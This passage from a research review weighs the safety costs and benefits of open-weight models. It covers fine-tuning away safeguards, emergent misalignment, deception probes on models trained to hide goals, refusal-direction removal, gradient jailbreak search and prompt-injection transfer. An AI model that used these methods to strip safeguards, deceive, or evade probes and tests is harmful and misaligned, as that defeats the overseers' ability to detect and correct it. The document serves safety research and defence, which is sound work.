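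The results of Che and colleagues are also relevant to closed models, which users can attack only through inputs. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried an input attack it had kept secret from most of the researchers, and fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a pessimistic estimate of what users might achieve with prompts nobody has invented yet. The estimate is rough, and since every model in the study was derived from the same small Llama, the pattern may not hold for other models.

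Developers have been slow to run such tests. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported pre-release testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering, even though anyone who downloaded the models could tamper with them. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered tampering attacks, defences and standard measurements into one toolkit, so developers now have less reason to skip these tests.

### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

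Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

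Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on these sets and tested them on 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious or unethical behaviour. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

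The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, which suggests that the training did not simply wear away the model's habit of refusing. Mild misalignment appeared even when some of the training data was correct, with 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers wrong.

Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters from its original training text, some of them villains. Acting like a villain makes the model more likely to give bad advice, which lowers the loss, but it also affects everything else the model writes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this account on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that in these models, too, the training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

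How far the effect extends to other models is less clear. Domingues and colleagues ran 104 fine-tunes (8 models × 13 datasets) and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Since some models behaved badly quite often to begin with, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

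A rise from 0.20 to 0.60 would be a shift of 0.50. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. Qwen3.8's shift may be small because the adapter did not reach much of its unusual architecture. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but it increased discrimination by 0.18.

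The evidence on reversing the effect is also unsettled. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on good code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples also seemed to realign its models almost at once, but that most of this improvement came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. This is a good reason to repeat the GPT-4o experiment with answers of matched length, though it doesn't overturn the original result.

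### Retraining gpt-oss as an attacker would

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025 partly on its tests of a deliberately altered version of the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training systems to make a version that almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

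They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin, but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

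The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused any of the tasks, so there was no refusal to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. It scored below o3 throughout. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. The company used the comparison with other open-weight models to argue that the release would add little in biology.

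The comparison with other open models is cautious, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so probably underestimated them. The finding about High is less reliable, because it shows only what one team achieved with the data and tools it had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-prepared attacker might have got further. The finding also applies only to a model from August 2025, and removing safeguards exposes more capability in larger models.

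Still, testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have measured its willingness to answer rather than its ability. On one test of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the altered version outscored the human experts. Che and colleagues faced the same problem with unlearning. In both cases, the defenders had to alter the model as an attacker would to learn what an attacker could get from it.

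Che and colleagues were able to release 64 of their unlearned models for others to study, but OpenAI kept the altered gpt-oss private and described its training only in outline. Outsiders who want to check OpenAI's result therefore have to retrain the model themselves.

### One success or many experiments

Built-in safeguards are cheap to train away. As early as October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had done so for less than $200. Many attackers don't have to pay even that, because they can use models that others have altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

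An attacker needs the training to work once, while a researcher usually needs to know how often it works and why. Suppose, as an invented example, that each fine-tuning run has a 30% chance of producing some effect. With p as that chance and n as the number of runs:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

standard error of the estimated rate = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

After five runs, the attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success and can discard the failures. A researcher who does the same five runs can estimate the success rate only to within about 20 percentage points. Narrowing that to five points takes 84 runs, and a matched control requires another 84.

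Real studies often fall well short of this. Domingues and colleagues could do only one run for each of their 104 combinations, so they cannot say how much their results would vary if they trained the same model again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained each of its flawed models five times at sizes of 7 to 20 billion weights, but only once at 70 billion, for lack of computing power. Access to the weights lets researchers run these experiments, but they still need enough computing power to do so.

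However, removing a model's safeguards helps attackers only to the extent that the model is more capable than those that already comply, such as GLM-5.2. Researchers also build on one another's work, as Kane and colleagues did with the AuditBench models, but attackers share their altered models too, and those are ready to use. Attackers therefore gain from retraining more quickly and reliably than researchers do. Researchers' gains could be worth more in the long run, but that depends on developers acting on what researchers learn.

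### What fine-tuning services already allow

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, and the developer does the training and keeps the weights. If researchers and attackers can both retrain closed models this way, publishing weights adds less to what each can already do.

This is partly true. Researchers first found emergent misalignment, perhaps the most surprising result of this research, in GPT-4o, a closed model. The NTIA, a US government agency, acknowledged in a 2024 report that users can get around some closed models' safeguards by fine-tuning the models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the best-known demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning services for closed models.

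But a service limits attackers in ways that a download does not. The developer can inspect the training data, watch how the customer uses the altered model and close the account. The altered model also stays on the developer's computers, so the customer cannot share copies of it. These controls are imperfect. Wang and colleagues warn that a filter for malicious data might miss incorrect data that otherwise looks innocuous, and their experiments show how much damage such data can do. Even so, an attacker using a service risks losing the model at any moment, unlike one with a downloaded copy.

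Researchers who have only a fine-tuning service can't compare a model's activations before and after training. The service was enough to discover emergent misalignment, but explaining it required that comparison. Wang and colleagues could make it with GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI, while Vetter and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, used open-weight models. Customers of a fine-tuning service also can't do what Sheshadri and colleagues did and publish altered models for others to audit. A filter that blocks harmful training data might also block the bad advice a researcher deliberately trains on.

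Some of these losses are avoidable. Kane and colleagues suggest modifying existing services to let auditors train only a fraction of the weights, so their method would work on a closed model without the auditor holding a copy. Hosted fine-tuning designed for researchers could avoid more of the losses. The services that developers sell today already cover many experiments that need only a model's answers before and after training, and the case for publishing weights is weakest for those experiments.

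## Reading and altering the model's internal activity

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its activations and overwrite them partway through a calculation. Recording them shows what information they contain, and overwriting them shows whether that information affects what the model does next. Both operations leave the weights unchanged. The fine-tuning services for closed models don't offer either operation.

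### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether some concept is present. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is a list of learned numbers (one per activation), and b is a learned constant. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a probability.

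To test whether a model represents that a text is in French, a researcher runs a few hundred French and English sentences through the model, records h for each, and trains w and b to tell the two groups apart. A real h has thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. If training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then a sentence with h = (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p = 0.88 and the probe classes it as French. A sentence with h = (0.2, 1.0) scores −1.1, so p = 0.25.

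A probe can learn the wrong thing. One trained to detect French might detect recipes instead if all its French examples came from cookbooks. Testing it on other French texts would show the mistake.

### Splitting activations into features

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary model that produces "features", starts from unlabelled activations instead. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe its two steps:

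f = g(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first step converts h into a much longer list, f, in which g sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the few entries that remain. In its basic form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 contain about 16,000 to about a million features, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active at a time.

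Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common, so the name is a guess. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, identified features that were strongly active when a model got stuck repeating itself. The team expected harmless repetition to involve different features, but the same ones were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question.

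Training a full set of these dictionaries is expensive, so most outside researchers depend on someone publishing one. Google published a set that covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion weights, and its licence lets anyone reuse it. Google DeepMind's browser demo on Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets people explore safety-relevant features of the largest model without running it. The Qwen team published 14 sets for seven models of up to 35 billion weights. Both companies trained their dictionaries on private text, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). That paper describes a set for Qwen3 chat models that was trained on public text so that others can reproduce it.

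These published dictionaries fail to reconstruct much of the variation in activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the missing share at 23% for one dictionary from the original Gemma Scope and 32% to 42% for six dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. If a search finds no feature for a concept, the concept may therefore be in the part the dictionary missed. Google DeepMind's team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but hopes others will find the release useful.

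### Changing activations to test a cause

A probe can find information that the model has but does not use. To check, researchers change the activations and let the model carry on:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction that represents the concept, and α sets how much of it to add, or to subtract if α is negative. In the French example, using w as the direction with α = −1 moves h from (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.05. The change was designed to lower that estimate, so the useful test is whether the model now continues in English. A careful researcher also makes an equally large change in an unrelated direction for comparison, because any large enough change will alter the output somehow.

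The Qwen team ran a version of this experiment on a real fault in their models, which sometimes switched to Chinese while answering in another language. In all five models they examined, activity on a Chinese-language feature rose over the tokens before the first Chinese token. Reducing that activity just before the switch made switching rarer, and larger reductions had more effect. Reducing the activity of an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect.

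The team then trained models with a penalty for activating the Chinese feature when the text was in another language. With the larger of two training sets, the penalty cut the share of answers containing unwanted Chinese from 0.81% under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion. Because this training changes the weights, users of the finished model don't need to intervene in its activations.

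Auditors can also stress-test a model by altering its activations. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues point out that some failures, such as backdoors, are hard to trigger with any input an auditor is likely to try but easier to trigger by disturbing the model internally. If a model still behaves well when disturbed this way, auditors have stronger grounds for confidence than if it had only passed input tests.

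### Probes for lies

Much of the safety research on reading activations aims to detect deception. In 2025 a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using pairs of honest and deceptive responses. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the probes had ranking scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5. Goyal and colleagues used the same measure for their lie detectors. But the probes also reacted to some conversations that were about deception but not deceptive, much as the French probe might react to recipes.

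The Apollo team reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. Anyone with the hardware could have made this check, because the code and the model were public.

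A probe can have a high ranking score and still miss most deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Google's closed Gemini model working as an agent, ran them through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for false statements had a ranking score of 0.979, but with false alarms held to 1% it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive records. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, a detector with those rates would flag about 19 of the lies and 99 honest replies.

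A probe's performance also depends on which lies researchers train it on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions given to the model explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the ranking score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results.

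A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a lie, since a model trained to make a false statement may believe it or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief or pursue a hidden behaviour, and to deny it when asked. They looked for the belief in the models' written reasoning, and for two kinds of model they also tested whether it affected unrelated tasks. One model had learned that its user was a woman. It denied knowing the user's gender, but used the feminine "je suis allée" when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French.

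They compared these models with ones that lied because a prompt told them to. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
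| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Detection of instructed lies improved with model capability across 31 open-weight models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion weights. The best detector of trained-in lies was a separate language model that read the written reasoning and scored 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the cases where the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning. Part of the probes' decline came from where the alarm threshold was set. Both probes still had a ranking score of 0.75, so they had kept some of the signal.

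Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of hidden behaviour by using more varied training data and larger probes. Their team at the nonprofit FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts, each with enough information to show whether the model's last statement was false. They then tested the probes on lies that no transcript could reveal, because two models would deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one that underperformed at maths.

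Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, so the team also collected truthful and deceptive answers to 90 questions on these subjects. Every type of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is the most encouraging result for reading activations, because the falsehoods arose in ordinary development and were not trained in for research.

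An audit based on probes could still miss a hidden goal if the auditor questioned the model in only one role. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that when the model talks to free users, it may not believe it has the goal.

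### Larger models and recognised tests

The published feature sets cover fairly small models, but outside researchers have worked on larger ones. In their 2026 review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, citing work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3, which shows that a nonprofit with enough computing power can study even the largest open-weight models.

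Altering activations could also help evaluate models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone with the weights could train a probe to find the internal signal that a model recognises a test, weaken that signal, and rerun the test. If the model then behaved worse than it did after an unrelated change of the same size, its good behaviour probably depended partly on knowing about the test. Outputs alone can't settle this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

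Researchers would still need to interpret the result carefully, because reducing the signal might also remove other things, as the repetition features suggest. Cooney and colleagues list models' awareness of being tested as one obstacle to making confident claims about what a model believes.

### Refusal: one finding, two uses

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that refusal depends on a simple internal feature, and others soon used the finding to remove models' safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer.

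The count includes models altered in other ways, such as retraining, and doesn't show how many people used them or for what. Some are capable, though. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems and took down one altered GLM-5.3 in October, but others marketed in similar terms remained. Arditi told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

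Later research complicated the original finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each category has its own pattern of activity, but they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's internal activity still indicates that the request is harmful. A developer that runs its own model could use a probe to detect that signal and block the answer.

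Defenders have also used internal features to improve safety training. The Qwen team identified features associated with safety in a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, then generated training examples to activate them. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on 4,000 of these examples plus 4,000 ordinary safety examples, and another on 8,000 ordinary safety examples. The first copy handled 77.75% of test prompts correctly, compared with 71.75% for the second. With only ordinary safety examples, it took 120,000 to reach 78.75%.

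The model trained on the new examples complied with 24% of harmful requests, slightly more than the other model's 22%. Its entire advantage came from wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests, 20.5% instead of 34.5%. The new examples therefore made the model more useful but not harder to misuse, though a developer might accept stricter safety training if it came with fewer needless refusals.

Representation rerouting, which trains a model to divert its activations when it processes hazardous material, comes closer to making the model robust. In tests by Che and colleagues, it held up well against attacks through inputs but not against fine-tuning, so it helps a developer that keeps the weights private much more than one that publishes them.

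### Who gains from each operation

Reading activations should help researchers more than attackers. An attacker mostly wants a particular output and can see whether the model produced it, whereas a researcher wants to know why the model produced it and whether it would do so in other situations. Altering activations should help both, because attackers want to change what the model does and researchers can use such changes to test their explanations of its behaviour.

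The evidence supports this for people who carry out the operations themselves, but publishing the results lets others use them without doing that work. The refusal finding came from research aimed at understanding models, and it also showed others where to intervene. They turned it into software that removes safeguards, then uploaded modified models that people can download and use without knowing what an activation is. This is close to the progression from insight to code to finished model that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

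The number of altered models may overstate how much the finding helped attackers, because fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove safeguards. The finding probably made removal easier and more common, but a determined person could have removed the safeguards from most of those models without it.

The researchers' advantage in reading is also smaller than the best scores imply, because more limited access sometimes works as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their largest probe with a simple check of the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the median score was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the check, which requires only grey-box access. Similarly, the best tool in AuditBench used ordinary conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also mentions the possibility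 that some apparent gains from internal access come from asking the model better questions.

Reading internal activity may become more valuable if the alternatives get worse. A model's written reasoning is currently one of the best places to look for a hidden belief, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have accidentally trained some models in ways that could make this reasoning less honest. Models are also getting better at doing tasks without writing any reasoning. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it could fail in other ways, and neither team tested its probes on models trained to evade them. Anyone with the weights and a published probe could attempt that training.

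Researchers can pass on much of what they learn from open-weight models, but probes have to be trained separately for each model. The statements in the FAR.AI transcripts are true or false regardless of which model processes them, so the developer of a closed model can use the same transcripts to train its own probes and run them on every conversation. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can leave a monitoring probe switched off, as they can other external safeguards. Much of the protection gained from reading open models' internal activity may therefore go to people who use models hosted on someone else's computers.

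## Searching for harmful inputs with gradients

Someone with a model's weights can also search for inputs that make it fail, without changing the model. Gradients guide the search by showing how small changes to the input would affect the output. Researchers use this method to find flaws and fix them through training, while attackers use it to find inputs that defeat safeguards. An input found on one model sometimes works on another, so these searches can affect people who never use the released model.

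### Why gradients beat trial and error

Suppose a sorting machine takes 100 measurements of an apple, adds some and subtracts the others, and accepts the apple as ripe if the total is positive. One ripe apple scores 4, and each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1. The maker wants to know whether errors that small could make the machine reject the apple.

A tester might move every measurement up or down by 0.1 at random. Most of the changes cancel out, so only about one attempt in 62,000 pushes the total below zero. The gradient shows which way each measurement moves the total. Moving all 100 in the direction that lowers it gives

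4 − (100 × 0.1) = −6

so one calculation finds a failure. Without the gradient, the tester could work out the same directions by changing one measurement at a time, but that would take 100 tests. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks that use only outputs work in a similar way. They spend many queries estimating a gradient that someone with the weights could calculate directly.

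In this example, we can also use the gradient to prove that the machine is safe. If each measurement could be wrong by only 0.03, the total could fall by at most 3, and the apple would always pass. The proof works because the machine only adds and subtracts. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a search has to take many small steps. The search can get stuck where every small step looks worse, even though there is a failure further away.

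### Text is harder to search than images

Gradient methods dominate attacks on image models because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. Text has no token halfway between two others, and Gemma 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token sequences. A searcher can use gradients to guess which replacements might help, but still has to test them.

This means gradient search takes a lot of computing. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared attacks by how much computing they used. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, gradient search needed about 400 trillion operations per request before half of a set of harmful requests succeeded. Having another model reword the requests took 39 trillion, and ready-made rewordings took 23 trillion. Neither of these two methods needs the weights. Gradient search took 20 times as much computing on this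 model as on the smallest in the family, while ready-made rewordings took only 2.8 times as much. Gradient search's success rate of 73% is probably an underestimate, because the experiment allowed each method just ten attempts and gradient search usually runs for much longer.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Skilled human attackers often do better than either method.

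Attackers who want a compliant model therefore have little reason to use gradient search, because they can fine-tune a downloaded copy instead of searching for a new input for every request. Gradient search makes more sense against a model that someone else runs, such as an AI agent built on an open-weight model. An attacker could download the same weights and search in private for text that would hijack the agent, and the operator would see nothing until the attack arrived.

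### Testing for the worst case

Researchers want to know both how a model usually behaves and how badly it can behave. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded within ten attempts.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made rewordings | 86% | 83% |
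| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |

The training helped against some attacks but made the model more vulnerable to those found by gradient search. An auditor who saw only outputs would have noticed only the improvement. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to resist attacks in natural language, whereas gradient search finds strange strings unlike anything in its safety training.

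They also tested Tulu 3, an open-weight model whose developer published versions from several stages of training. Gradient search succeeded on 31% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning and on 54% after the last. The success rate of ready-made rewordings rose from 50% to 90%. Later training had removed some of the earlier protection, and testing only the final version would not have shown this.

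### A defence that contains the attack

Adversarial training uses the failures that a search finds to make a model more robust. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the standard objective, which they credit to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the corresponding output, and L for the loss. The change to the input is δ, Δ is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over the data.

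In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the model do worst with its weights fixed. For the apple, this was the set of errors that lowered the total to −6. In the outer part, the minimum, the defender adjusts the weights so that even the worst change does little damage. Training alternates between the two.

Anyone who can run this defence can also run the attack, since the defence includes it. But the defender has much more to do, because an attacker can stop after solving the inner problem once, while the defender has to solve it for every training example and again whenever the weights change.

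The defence can also make a model less useful. Suppose the sorting machine learns to rely on only ten of its measurements, and the apple now scores 2. Errors of 0.1 in each can lower the total by at most 1, so the apple still passes. But the machine ignores 90 measurements that might have helped it sort less obvious apples.

Developers mainly want to prevent a language model from giving harmful answers, whatever the prompt. Hu and colleagues use a loss that is high when the model assigns high probability to a harmful answer and low probability to a refusal. They add a penalty for changing how the model responds to ordinary requests.

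### What adversarial training gains and costs

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes finding the worst change to a text as a hard combinatorial problem. Solving it repeatedly during training is often impractical, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), so many researchers change the numbers that represent the text instead. They can alter the row of numbers the model looks up for each token, or the activations in later layers. Both can be changed by tiny amounts, so researchers can use gradients directly.

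Even this takes a lot of computing, because the model has to run many times and training updates many weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computing needed for both. In tests on classification tasks, the method used 29.6% less computing on average than standard training in activation space.

Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The "any attack" column gives the share of harmful requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

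| What the training changes | Gradient search succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 39% | 100% | 66% |
| Token rows | 4% | 88% | 46% |
| Activations | 9% | 94% | 44% |
| Text and token rows | 4% | 77% | 46% |
| Token rows, with more varied requests | 8% | 36% | 46% |

All four kinds of training worked well against gradient search. The first three still failed against natural-sounding requests unlike those in their training data. To address this, Hu and colleagues developed the method in the last row, which uses another model to write 16 varied requests for each harmful behaviour. Attacks succeeded less than half as often overall against this method as against the next best one. Every method made the model refuse many more harmless requests, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than three percentage points.

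At a given model size, the attacker also seems to have the advantage in computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) estimates how much each side needs to keep attacks succeeding 2% of the time. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling theirs. Larger models improved the defender's position, and if that trend continued, attack would eventually require more computing power than defence. The paper tested specific attacks on tasks such as spotting spam, so this is weak evidence about chatbots.

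Like representation rerouting, adversarial training does little against fine-tuning, so it mainly helps developers of closed models and operators who want their agents to resist other people's attacks.

### Why a failed search does not prove safety

A search may find nothing because it was too weak. The version of Llama trained on altered token rows looked very safe under gradient search, which succeeded 4% of the time, but four other attacks raised the success rate to 88%.

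A defence can also hide the gradient without removing the failure. If the sorting machine rounded its total to the nearest whole number, tiny changes to the measurements would almost never change the result. The gradient would be zero nearly everywhere, so the search would have no direction to follow, but the same errors would still make the machine reject the apple. Someone with full access could remove the rounding and search again, while someone who saw only "ripe" or "unripe" might never know why the search had stalled.

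Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, trial and error, other AI models and a competition with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones.

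Many of the successful attacks didn't use gradients, so this is better evidence for persistent testing than for white-box access. But white-box access does let testers try more methods, including perturbing the activations directly.

### When an attack carries over to another model

Releasing a model's weights can also create risks and benefits for models whose developers never published theirs, because harmful inputs found on one model sometimes work on others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that some harmful inputs developed on open models also worked on leading closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

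Later studies found transfer less reliable. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text, and found it very difficult to make one image that jailbroke many of them. According to *Snare* (2026), harmful inputs almost never transferred between a model and lightly fine-tuned versions of it, in either direction. An operator who fine-tunes an open-weight model may therefore get some accidental protection, though an attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could run the search on those instead.

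Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for harmful inputs on a small open model and tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The inputs worked on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so further searching on the small model didn't help. Both models came from Alibaba, and neither had the filters and monitoring that protect a commercial service, so the rate against a real closed model could be lower. Searching on a larger model, or one more similar to the target, might raise it.

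To explain these results, Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient search mostly finds inputs that exploit quirks of one model, and that these rarely work on others. Other inputs are natural requests that many models handle badly because the models learned from much of the same text. These requests are more likely to transfer, and people or other AI models can often write them without access to any weights.

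The direction of transfer also matters. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that inputs developed on a Llama model with stronger safety training worked better on a weaker Qwen model than inputs developed on Qwen did on Llama. Prompt injections written by people in a large public competition showed a similar pattern. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, then tried 2,679 of them on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

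Only 44 of the attacks in that test came from Opus 4.5, and contestants could adapt attacks that worked on one model to another. Still, the pattern suggests that a weakly protected open model is a poor place to develop attacks on a well-protected closed one. It also means attacks first found on closed models can threaten open ones.

Making open models more robust might also make them more useful for developing attacks on other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image models and found that harmful inputs made on the adversarially trained ones transferred better. Language models may not behave the same way, but the results of Ball and colleagues make it plausible that they do.

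### Exposing closed models and repairing them

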